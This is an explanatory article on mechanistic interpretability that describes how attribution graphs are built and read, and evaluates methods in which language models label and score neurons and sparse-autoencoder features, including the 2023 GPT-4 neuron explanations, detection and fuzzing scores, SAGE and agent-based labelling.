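# Using language models to explain how the components of a neural network connect

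## Attribution graphs and the work of reading them by hand

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to describe the computation inside a trained neural network in terms a person can follow. Training produces this computation by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the network predicts text well, but it doesn't explain how the network makes its predictions. Researchers use circuit tracing to try to explain part of this computation. A circuit is the part of the computation that accounts for a given behaviour, and researchers trace one by identifying the internal parts that contributed to an output and measuring how they influenced one another. The result is usually an attribution graph, a diagram of these influences for a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave these graphs their present form in *Circuit Tracing*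 (2025).

Anyone can now easily generate an attribution graph on Neuronpedia, a public website for inspecting the internals of language models. Reading one by hand is slow, because even a trimmed graph can have hundreds of nodes and a person has to work out what each of them does. Several research groups have therefore begun using language models to read the graphs. How far to trust these readings depends on what a graph contains and how much of the usual explanation comes from the reader rather than the graph.

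### The parts of a language model

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and assigns tokens with higher logits a higher probability of coming next. The model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token position. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so later layers can still use what earlier layers added.

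Attention layers move information between positions. Each consists of several attention heads. A head computes how much weight to give each earlier token and copies over a transformed version of what the stream holds there. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time. They consist of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function and adds the result back. A neuron's activation is the size of its response. Any of these parts can serve as a component, the unit that an explanation is about.

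Single neurons are awkward to use as components because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual conjecture is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each direction, called a feature, is active on few inputs and often corresponds to something recognisable, such as Texas or the letter D at the start of a word.

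A sparse autoencoder re-describes what a layer holds at one moment, though, and leaves the layer's computation as opaque as before. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used a different device for this reason. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to reproduce its output by way of sparse features, so that it can stand in for the layer. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each take input at one layer and write to all the later ones. A feature's activation is

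a = JumpReLU(W · x)

where x is the residual stream at the feature's layer, W is a set of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero. The stand-in for an MLP layer's output is then the sum, over all features at that layer or earlier, of activation times a learned output vector. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the amount of activity.

The substitution is imperfect. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. When they replaced every MLP layer of an 18-layer research model with its best transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the moderately difficult prompts they tested.

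An alternative is to use the raw neurons, though they are harder to label. In comparisons by Ameisen and colleagues, neurons did clearly worse than transcoders. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that circuits of MLP neurons are about as sparse as circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) build on that result in *ADAG* and use neurons throughout, so they don't need to train a transcoder and they avoid its reconstruction error.

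### Building a graph for one prompt

The starting point is a prompt and one or more candidate next tokens whose logits need explaining. The construction then runs as follows.

1. Choose the components. The researcher either substitutes transcoder features for the MLP layers or keeps the neurons. With transcoders, the part of each MLP output that the features fail to reproduce goes back in as a fixed extra term, an "error node". With that correction the substitute matches the original model exactly on this prompt.

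2. Freeze the nonlinear parts. The researcher runs the model once, records how much weight each attention head gave to each token, and from then on treats those weights as constants. The same goes for the denominators that the model uses to rescale its residual stream. Between one transcoder feature and the next, everything is now linear. Arora and colleagues, who keep the neurons, also treat each neuron's nonlinear function as multiplication by whatever factor it applied on this input.

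3. Score each component by multiplying its activation by a gradient:

   score = m × ∂T/∂m

Here m is the activation and T is the quantity to explain, which in ADAG is the sum of the five highest logits. The gradient is the change in T per unit change in m. A neuron with activation 2 and gradient 0.5 therefore gets a score of 1, an estimate of how much it added to T. By default, ADAG keeps neurons that score above 0.5% of T.

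4. Compute the edges. The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is a × w, where a is the activation of s and w is the summed strength of all straight paths from s to t, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.

5. Prune. Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values, rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to one, and add up the strength of all paths from a node to the output, however many steps they take. They then keep the nodes that carry roughly 80 per cent of the total influence.

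Pruning usually cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and edges about five-hundredfold. How much is left depends on a threshold that Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge is arbitrary. One of their graphs, for a prompt that ends in an acronym, had 236 nodes at a lenient threshold, 55 at the default and 27 at a strict one.

### What an edge means and what freezing leaves out

Suppose an edge of weight 3 runs from a Texas feature to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". On this prompt, the Texas feature contributes 3 units to the Austin feature's input through paths that include no other feature. The weights of all the edges into a feature add up to its total input before the threshold is applied. A negative weight means that the first feature suppresses the second.

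An attribution graph describes what a model does on a single prompt. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint review by several laboratories, calls the graphs "execution traces" and contrasts them with general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds any two numbers.

Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what an attention head copied from one position to another, but not why the head attended to that position. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a sentence that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph contains edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it omits the more interesting step, in which a head picked out "Sally" because it followed an earlier "Aunt". The same thing happens with a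 multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active on the correct option, but it omits how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues describe the graphs as "essentially useless" in many such cases. Later work has extended the method to attention, though the graphs in most public tools still use frozen attention patterns.

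Two other gaps affect both human and machine readers of a graph. First, inactive features do not appear, even when their inactivity matters. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that known names suppress, and a default graph omits these features when their suppression explains the answer. Second, error nodes have no inputs, so a reader cannot trace the computation back past them. In the graph for a malware request with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and nobody could trace where the refusal came from.

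### The Dallas example

The standard test case is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a capable model completes with "Austin". The model could get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a direct link between the two cities. Both routes give the same output, so telling them apart requires looking inside the model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt, and other groups have since repeated the analysis on open models.

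A person reading the graph goes through its nodes one at a time. For each feature, they look at the texts on which it is most active, the tokens it promotes or suppresses, and its neighbours in the graph. They put features that appear to do the same job into a named group, called a supernode. Arora and colleagues use the following names, among others, for supernodes in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta.

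| Supernode | What the name refers to |
|---|---|
| Dallas | the city in the prompt |
| state, capital | the words that fix the question |
| Texas | the intermediate answer, which the prompt never mentions |
| say a capital | promotes the names of capital cities |
| say Austin | promotes the token "Austin" |

Researchers name the "say X" groups for what their features do to the output, and the other groups, such as Texas, for what their features are active on. "Say X" features are common in late layers and easy to misread, because a feature that promotes "Austin" is typically active on whatever word comes just before "Austin".

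In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the graph contains the two-step route, in which Texas features become active and then "say Austin" features do. *The Circuits Research Landscape* reports that it also contains shortcuts directly from Dallas to Austin. So both hypotheses about the model were partly right, and the summary "the model works out the state, then the capital" omits the shortcuts.

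Analysts group features into supernodes partly because a single concept often occupies several features. In the acronym prompt, three features were active on "Digital", for different spellings and contexts of the word, but only its first letter mattered. Ameisen and colleagues also wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. A group called "say during" is therefore partly the analyst's construction. The right grouping also depends on the claim being made. The three "Digital" features belong together for an acronym but might not for a question about electronics. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically, by their output vectors and by their connections, but found no method that covered the groupings they needed. They did not measure the coherence of their supernodes and left readers to judge it.

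### Completeness and replacement

A simplified graph with a few named groups of features omits most of the original graph, and two scores measure how much it keeps. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) defines both. Completeness is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from grouped features, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. Replacement is the share of the influence from the input tokens to the output logits that passes only through grouped features.

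Replacement is the stricter measure because losses multiply along a path. Suppose a token feeds one feature, that feature feeds a second, and the second feeds the output. If each link supplies 80 per cent of the next node's input and unexplained sources supply the rest, completeness is 0.80, but only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent, of the influence on the output traces back to the token through these links.

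For the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, Neuronpedia features a human-annotated graph with 21 features in five supernodes. Birardi and Paulo report a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. By replacement, the stricter measure, this graph, which the field treats as exemplary, covers less than a third of the influence that leads from the prompt to "Austin". The low score is less serious than it sounds, because analysts deliberately leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features that register that an arithmetic prompt is arithmetic. Neither score depends on the labels, so swapping "Texas" and "capital" would leave both unchanged.

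### Changing a component to see what happens

In an intervention, the researcher changes a component's value while the model runs and observes the output, which gives evidence about what the component does. Ablation removes the component's contribution by setting its activation to zero or replacing it with an average or a value from some other text. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a component with a constant non-zero value can look essential when it is set to zero and irrelevant when its value is replaced with one from another text. Activation patching copies in the component's value from a different, chosen prompt. If patching the Texas group with values from a prompt about a Californian city turned "Austin" into "Sacramento", that would be good evidence that the group represents the state. Steering multiplies or adds to an activation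 to strengthen the component or reverse its effect.

The logit lens is often used alongside these techniques. It applies the model's final step, which converts the residual stream into logits, directly to a component's output vector, and lists the tokens that the vector promotes or suppresses, without changing anything in the model. People reading graphs use it to find "say X" features.

The intervention results in *Circuit Tracing* mostly agreed with the graphs, with some exceptions. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to use one path for the final digit and others for the answer's rough size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the rough size and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

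Successful interventions prove less than they seem to, for a reason that Ameisen and colleagues themselves point out. If attention stays frozen, the experiment will almost certainly confirm an edge from A to B, because both measure the same linear effect. The effects further along, at C and at the output, are more informative, and the evidence there is mixed. Over 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a respectable correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation. But when the researchers compared the substitute model with the real one after a disturbance, the two agreed fairly well one layer later and diverged increasingly over the layers after that. The researchers also often had to push features well past zero to change the output, and they typically tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

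### Three jobs, and what they cost

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) report in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that fully annotating one graph takes a researcher one to two hours, a figure they take from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Birardi and Paulo give about two hours per prompt for an experienced reader, also based on earlier work. Because both figures are second-hand, they are best treated as rough estimates. Users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by the time of the 2025 review. At one to two hours each, reading them all in full would take between 7,000 and 14,000 hours, or several years of one person's work.

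Those hours go to grouping components and describing the groups, which are two of the three jobs in producing an explanation. The other job is finding a circuit, which means deciding which components mattered. Researchers had largely automated this before attribution graphs existed, and they have a standard for judging the result. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes a circuit as the minimal subgraph whose behaviour is faithful to that of the whole model on a task. Grouping means deciding which components to treat as one, and describing means saying in words what each group does and how the groups together produce the output. Neither has a comparable standard, and a circuit can pass every test of faithfulness while its labels are wrong.

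Experts sometimes mislabel features. Addition is the easiest case to check, because a researcher can test a feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found numerous mistakes in the labels they had given the same features from example texts alone. For instance, they had labelled one feature "sums ending in 5" because a 5 followed in the examples, but the feature was for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They ask how much worse the errors must be among dozens of features related to refusal, where no complete table exists. At the time, they still found human labels more reliable than their automatic system's. *The Circuits Research Landscape* listed as an open question how well language models can interpret an attribution graph.

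### Held-out tests

An explanation written to fit a set of observations will usually fit them. A held-out test uses texts, prompts, tasks or interventions that played no part in writing or selecting the explanation. How strict the test is depends on what is new in it.

| What is new | Example for the Dallas circuit |
|---|---|
| Text | Given only the label "Texas", predict which of a set of unseen passages activate the group. |
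| Prompts of the same kind | Predict that a prompt about a city in another state activates a group for that state, in the same role. |
| Tasks | Apply the same method, without adjustment, to a different kind of question. |
| Interventions | Predict what an untried change to the Texas group does to the output, then make the change. |

The grades test different things, and passing one does not mean passing the next. For example, if someone labels a "say Austin" feature by the words it is active on, the label can predict activation on new text perfectly and still be wrong about the feature's effect. A new task usually tests the method rather than any single explanation. Birardi and Paulo, for instance, developed their procedure on state capitals, worried that they had fitted it to that template, and then ran it unchanged on questions about books, company founders and painters.

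Selecting the best result is the easiest way to spoil such a test. If a system writes five labels, scores them all on the same passages and reports the best, that score is no longer held-out, even if the system never saw the passages while writing the labels. The same problem arises when a researcher tries an intervention at several strengths and layers and keeps the combination that works. The hand analyses of 2025 were only partly held-out. The analysts intervened after reading the graph, and the results could have contradicted their reading, as the answer 91 did, but they chose the layer and strength while looking at the results.

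## Labelling single neurons and features: GPT-4 on GPT-2 and its successors

The usual method for labelling components with a language model dates from May 2023, two years before attribution graphs took their present form. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short description of each of the 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. That was too many labels to check by eye, so they tested each one automatically by having a second language model try to predict the neuron's activations from the label alone.

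### The explainer and the simulator

The procedure runs as follows.

1. Run the model under study over many short excerpts of text. Record the neuron's activation at every token and rescale it to a whole number from 0 to 10.
2. Show the explainer, GPT-4, a handful of the excerpts on which the neuron was most active, with the activation next to each token, and ask for a short label.
3. Give the simulator, also GPT-4, the label and some excerpts without the activations, and have it predict a number from 0 to 10 for each token. The prediction is an average over the simulator's own uncertainty, so if it gives even odds to 8 and 10, the predicted value is 9.
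4. Compute the correlation between the predictions and the true activations. This is the simulation score. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron, and 0 means that they are no help.

Suppose a neuron is active on Texan cities, and the test excerpt is "Dallas beat Boston in Houston". One explainer labels the neuron "names of cities" and another labels it "cities in Texas".

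| Token | True activation | Predicted from "names of cities" | Predicted from "cities in Texas" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| beat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Boston | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Houston | 10 | 9 | 10 |

To get the correlation, we subtract each column's mean from its values, multiply the true and predicted differences for each token, and add up the products. We then divide this total by the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squared differences. This gives 70 / √(102 × 84), or 0.76, for "names of cities" and 110 / √(102 × 120), or 0.99, for "cities in Texas".

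Almost all of the difference between the two labels' scores comes from the word "Boston". On an excerpt that mentioned only Texan cities, they would have scored about the same, so whether the score can reveal an overly broad label depends on the choice of test excerpts. The correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so a simulator that predicted exactly half the true value at every token would still score 1.

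Most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample of excerpts may contain no activity, leaving nothing to correlate. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes on the method, explains that Bills and colleagues therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, calculated on a mix of excerpts that strongly activate the neuron and randomly chosen ones. These scores are higher than scores on random text alone, and most later work adopted them.

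Bills and colleagues also proposed a stricter test, ablation scoring. It puts the simulator's predictions into GPT-2 XL in place of the neuron's real activations and measures how far the model's output probabilities move. The score is

1 − (shift caused by the predicted activations) / (shift caused by the neuron's constant average)

A score of 1 means that the model behaves as if nothing had changed, and 0 means that the label was no more useful than knowing the neuron's average activation. This score is closer to what someone studying circuits wants, but it takes a lot of compute, and the researchers mostly relied on correlation because they found it a reasonable proxy.

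### What the 2023 labels achieved

Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had labels that scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting". Scores were lower in later layers, and much lower for models larger than GPT-2 XL. They rose only slowly as the explainer model got stronger. GPT-4 could raise its scores by thinking up possible counterexamples and revising the label after seeing the neuron's activations on them, but people still wrote better labels.

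One experiment suggested that much of the trouble lay with the neurons. The researchers searched for a direction in the layer's activations that a label could predict well, alternating between writing a label for the current direction and adjusting the direction towards the simulator's predictions. Atkinson and Feucht report that the directions found in layer 10 had an average score of 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison favours the directions, since the search optimised the score itself. But the result is consistent with the approach of the sparse autoencoders that appeared later in 2023, which also look for more readable directions but don't use labels to find them.

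OpenAI listed four limits of the method. A short label can't describe a neuron that represents many concepts, or a concept people have no word for. The label describes only the text that activates the neuron, not what the neuron does next, so a neuron that activates on full stops could be there to capitalise the next word or to count sentences. The label also omits the mechanism that activates the neuron, so a high-scoring label describes a correlation and may fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. Finally, the procedure takes a lot of computing.

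Sparse autoencoders have eased the first problem, and cheaper scoring has eased the last. The second and third matter most for anyone interpreting a circuit. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) soon added to the doubts by reporting high error rates even among the labels to which GPT-4 assigned the highest confidence.

### Detection and fuzzing instead of simulation

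A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, and running the simulator on that many is too expensive. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the explainer but replaces the simulator with easier tasks. The explainer, the open model Llama 3.1 70B, receives 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200, most of it for scoring.

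Detection, the simplest of the new tasks, tests whether a label picks out the right kind of passage. A language model, the scorer, receives the label and a shuffled set of short passages, and answers yes or no to whether the component is active anywhere in each one. Fuzzing tests whether the label picks out the right words. Some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether the marks are in the right places. For the Texan neuron, the scorer should answer yes to a passage with "Dallas" marked and no to one with "beat" marked.

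Paulo and colleagues had another reason for the change besides cost. A sparse feature is active on less than 0.01 per cent of texts, so the main thing to predict is whether it is active, rather than how strongly. But simulation scoring concentrates on the active texts, where a label that is far too broad lowers the score only slightly. Detection and fuzzing can use as many inactive passages as active ones.

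The table below gives the estimated cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each. The last column is a rank correlation over 800 labels, which measures how closely each task's ranking of the labels matches the ranking from simulation.

| Method | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Agreement with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 | 0.44 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 | 0.75 |
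| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 | |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | $219,100 | |

The cheaper form of simulation needs the scorer's probabilities for tokens in its prompt, which the companies behind the best closed models don't release. A stronger scorer also improves simulation scores but hardly changes detection and fuzzing scores. Paulo and colleagues therefore suggest that the fair comparison is between detection and fuzzing with Llama and simulation with Claude, in which case the new tasks cost about a fiftieth as much. EleutherAI, the research group behind the work, estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

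Detection and simulation scores have a correlation of 0.44, so they often differ on which labels are good. For example, the label "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", for a feature in Gemma 2 9B, scores 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing scorer can easily tell a marked link from a marked non-link, but the simulator has to predict which part of the link activates the feature, which the label doesn't specify. Another label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scores 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, because it identifies the right words but is too vague about where they occur. These cases support Paulo and colleagues' recommendation to use more than one score.

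Guessing would score about 0.5 on detection and fuzzing, since the scorer sees equal numbers of active and inactive passages. In one of the paper's typical set-ups, the median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, about halfway between guessing and a perfect score. Labels assigned at random scored 0.51, and labels for an untrained autoencoder scored about 0.55.

The choice of passages shown to the explainer also affects the result. Bills and colleagues used the passages that activated the neuron most strongly. Paulo and colleagues found that this produces clear labels that miss much of what activates the feature. For one feature, the top passages led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Passages from the whole range of activation led to a clumsier label that also covered "buff" and "Buffy", and raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. But a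 feature for descriptions of food got a good label from its top passages (0.89) and a useless one about prepositions and articles from the wider sample (0.54). The wider sample does better on average, but an evaluation that used only top passages would not have shown this.

### Whether the scoring texts were new

A label's score is held-out only if the scoring excerpts differ from the ones the explainer was given. Two second-hand accounts suggest that Bills and colleagues used different excerpts. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a protocol modelled on theirs, and the only change it mentions is a cheaper simulator. In this protocol, the explainer gets five of the twenty most active excerpts, and the simulator gets five other highly active ones and five chosen at random. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) also describes the standard method as scoring on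 held-out texts.

Not everyone who used the method kept this safeguard. In *Jumping Ahead*, which introduced JumpReLU autoencoders, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini Flash label 1,000 features from each of 154 autoencoders, then predict activations on the same sequences it had used to write the labels. Their discussion nonetheless describes the score as an ability to predict "new activations". They used the scores to compare three kinds of autoencoder, and that comparison may well still be valid because all three had the same advantage. But the scores don't measure how accurate the labels are on unseen text.

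Paulo and colleagues say they scored explanations on different passages from those shown to the explainer. Their main comparisons used 100 active passages per feature, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 inactive ones. The scores are therefore held-out only in the weakest sense, because the new text comes from the same collection.

### Labels from effects on the output

None of these scores addresses OpenAI's second limit, that a label leaves out what the component does. Paulo and colleagues describe a Gemma 2 9B feature that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. It is active wherever such a word is likely to come next. Those contexts are too varied to describe simply, and the feature's ordinary label gets a detection score of only 0.6, but its effect is easy to describe. "Say Austin" features in the Dallas graph are of the same type.

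For such features, Paulo and colleagues have the explainer write a label from what the model generates when they steer the feature. They then score the label as follows:

S = average of [log p(label | steered text) − log p(label | normal text)]

Here p is the probability that a scorer model assigns to the label after reading the text. If the steered text makes the label "words about reputation" twice as probable as the normal text does, that adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the average. Strong enough steering makes any model repeat a single word, an effect that is trivial to describe. So the researchers compare interventions only at equal strength, measured by how far the steering shifts the model's output probabilities.

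In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, labels for trained features had higher intervention scores than labels for random features or labels assigned at random. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. At least some features that seemed impossible to interpret from their inputs could therefore be interpreted from their outputs, so a low fuzzing score is weak evidence that a component is meaningless.

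*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) has as its main proposal describing a feature both by the inputs that activate it and by what its activation does to the output. *SAGE* (Han, Xu et al., 2025) credits this approach with more accurate and more causal labels. It notes that Neuronpedia also uses both sources, by showing the explainer the tokens that activate a feature and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses according to the logit lens. ADAG extends both kinds of label to supernodes. The logit lens takes less compute than steering, but it captures only a component's direct effect on the output, not its effects through later layers.

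### SAGE: writing a sentence to test a label

A one-shot explainer has to guess from the examples it is given. A researcher would test the guess. For example, if a neuron seemed to respond to Texan cities, they would check whether it also responded to a sentence about Boston. Agents, language models that choose their own next step and see its result, can run the same kind of test. Atkinson and Feucht describe an early one, MAIA (2024), which generated and edited images to find out what activated the components of vision models.

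SAGE applies the idea to features in language models, using GPT-5 for every role. GPT-5 starts with the ten texts on which a feature is most active and writes several rival labels. For each label, it writes a sentence that should activate the feature, and the system runs the sentence through the model and measures the activation. GPT-5 then uses the result to accept the label, reject it, refine it, or keep it and try a different sentence. When every label has been settled or time runs out, a final step merges the accepted labels into one description. If two unrelated labels are accepted, the description includes both.

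The loop can make a label more precise. Neuronpedia labelled one feature in Qwen3-4B "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the label to the ending of "can't". For a feature that Neuronpedia associated with locks in multithreaded code, SAGE tested "He turned the lock on the door" and found that ordinary locks don't activate it. The top texts could not have settled either question, because they contain no similar examples that fail to activate the feature.

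Han and colleagues tested SAGE on 120 features, ten chosen at random from each of four layers in each of three models. They compared its labels with Neuronpedia-style labels that GPT-5 had written in one pass from the same examples. The averages below are over the twelve layers.

| Measure | One-shot label | SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Generative accuracy: share of new sentences, written from the label, that activate the feature to at least half its top level | 0.30 | 0.59 |
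| Predictive accuracy: simulation score on held-out texts | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Generative accuracy nearly doubled, and Han and colleagues highlight one layer where it rose 458 per cent, from 0.12 to 0.67 on ten features. But SAGE's loop discards labels whose sentences fail to activate the feature, so it selects for success on the final evaluation, which is the same kind of test with new sentences. SAGE's descriptions also tend to be long and to list exact trigger words, which makes it easier to write a sentence that activates the feature.

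Predictive accuracy is the better evidence because it is measured on texts that the explainer has not seen, and these include medium and low activations as well as high ones. SAGE scored higher in eleven of the twelve layers and tied in the other, with an average gain of 0.07. The improvement is consistent but modest, and the result for any single layer is weak evidence because it rests on ten features. Starting with fifteen rival labels instead of five raised predictive accuracy only from 0.648 to 0.667.

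### An agent that ranks rival labels

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system with two parts. One searches for features that distinguish groups of prompts, such as Spanish ones from the rest, and the other labels a given feature. The labelling part writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature according to its current label and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, and runs them all through the model. It then scores the label on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing, a language model's overall verdict, and the size of the gap in activation between the two sets of prompts. The agent revises the label to address the weakest measures, and repeats this up to four times. Finally, it ranks all the labels by their average position across the seven measures.

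For one feature in Gemma-2-2B, the one-shot label was about expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. It missed that the text was informal French, which the revised labels included. For another feature, the rival labels, one about code and equations and the other about medical research, remained about equally well supported, and the agent flagged the feature as having more than one meaning.

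The main result is how often a revised label came out on top of the ranking.

| Model that wrote the labels | Features | One-shot label ranked first | A revised label ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that revision consistently beats the one-shot label, but their figures don't support this, because each one-shot label is ranked against as many as four revised ones. If all five were equally good and ranked at random, a revised label would come first 80 per cent of the time. Gemini's result is almost exactly that. With Claude, a revised label won for 50 features out of 60, where chance would give 48. With GPT-4o mini, revision did worse than chance. In the larger of its two runs, the one-shot label ranked first for 39.1 per cent of features,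 and no single round of revision exceeded 18.1 per cent. The chance rate would be somewhat lower if the agent often stopped early and produced fewer revised labels, but the win rates alone can't establish an improvement.

The ranking is also not held-out, because the same measures guided the revisions and picked the winner, and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando describe no separate set of texts for a final check. Some of the measures are fragile. Detection uses only five passages of each kind. The fuzzing measure, as the paper's appendix defines it, marks one or two random tokens in an active passage and counts how often the scorer accepts them as the cause of the activation. Most random tokens are not the cause, so a scorer that correctly rejects them lowers the label's score.

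The system's search component provides a more independent check. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran it on a small model of Python code whose training had forced most weights to zero, and in which other researchers had already traced by hand how the model closes quotation marks. The search found two of the four neurons in that analysis, 863 for double quotes and 2790 for single quotes. The labelling component then described 14 neurons from the same search, and its labels predicted the neurons' responses to newly written test prompts with 75 per cent accuracy. The test is small, but the search did not use the hand analysis.

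Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. Labelling a feature with the agent takes 13 language model calls, compared with one for one-shot labelling, and costs about $0.006 with GPT-4o mini or an estimated $0.12 with GPT-5.4. At those prices, labelling all 236 nodes of the leniently pruned acronym graph would cost between $1.50 and $30.

### Scoring how strongly a component responds

The explainer and the scoring model have changed several times since 2023, but Zhang and Wang, writing in October 2026, still call the design of Bills and colleagues standard. They criticize the scores. Yes-or-no tasks such as detection ignore how strongly a feature responds. If the test passages are a random sample, a rare feature may not be active on any of them, and then even a wrong label gets a perfect score if the scoring model answers no every time. Paulo and colleagues avoid this by deliberately including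 passages where the feature is active, but their scores still ignore the strength of the response. The 0-to-10 scale of Bills and colleagues does record strength, but one extreme value can compress all the others into the bottom of the scale.

In Zhang and Wang's alternative, the scorer sees three texts, on which the feature has low, medium and high activation, and ranks them by activation using only the label. Guessing gives the right order one time in six. To compare the methods, they took 80 artificial features with known meanings and gave each a correct label and a false one that swapped medium and high activation. The correct label scored higher than the false one for all 80 features on the ranking task, for 67 on the binned scale, and for at most 22 on the yes-or-no and fuzzing-style tasks.

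They then applied the task to more than 28,000 features from over 600 autoencoders. The scorer ordered the texts correctly 64.1 per cent of the time for most features, but 61.8 per cent for the quarter that account for the largest share of total activation. The gap is small but persisted when they changed the explainer and the scorer. It matters for attribution graphs because, other things being equal, pruning is most likely to keep the features with the largest activations, and their labels are slightly worse than average.

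## What a high label score does not establish

Readers of an attribution graph take a component's label to describe both the kind of text the component responds to and its effect on what follows. The usual scores test only whether the label describes the text, and even then a high-scoring label can misdescribe much of the component's activity.

### Testing a label on the text it covers

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* treats a label as a claim that a neuron is active on every input the label describes and on no others. The researchers sampled 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose GPT-4 labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. To test the first part of the claim, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that each label covers and put each one in a sentence. To test the second part, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge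 whether the label covered it. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and found over 95 per cent of them valid.

On average, a neuron was active on 64 per cent of the inputs its label covered. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Labels covered, on average, 50 per cent of the inputs that activated their neurons. F1, which combines the two measures, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons. F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, but all 300 simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow would hide any relationship that wasn't strong. The test is also strict, because it counts any activation above zero, whereas GPT-4 wrote the labels from strong activations.

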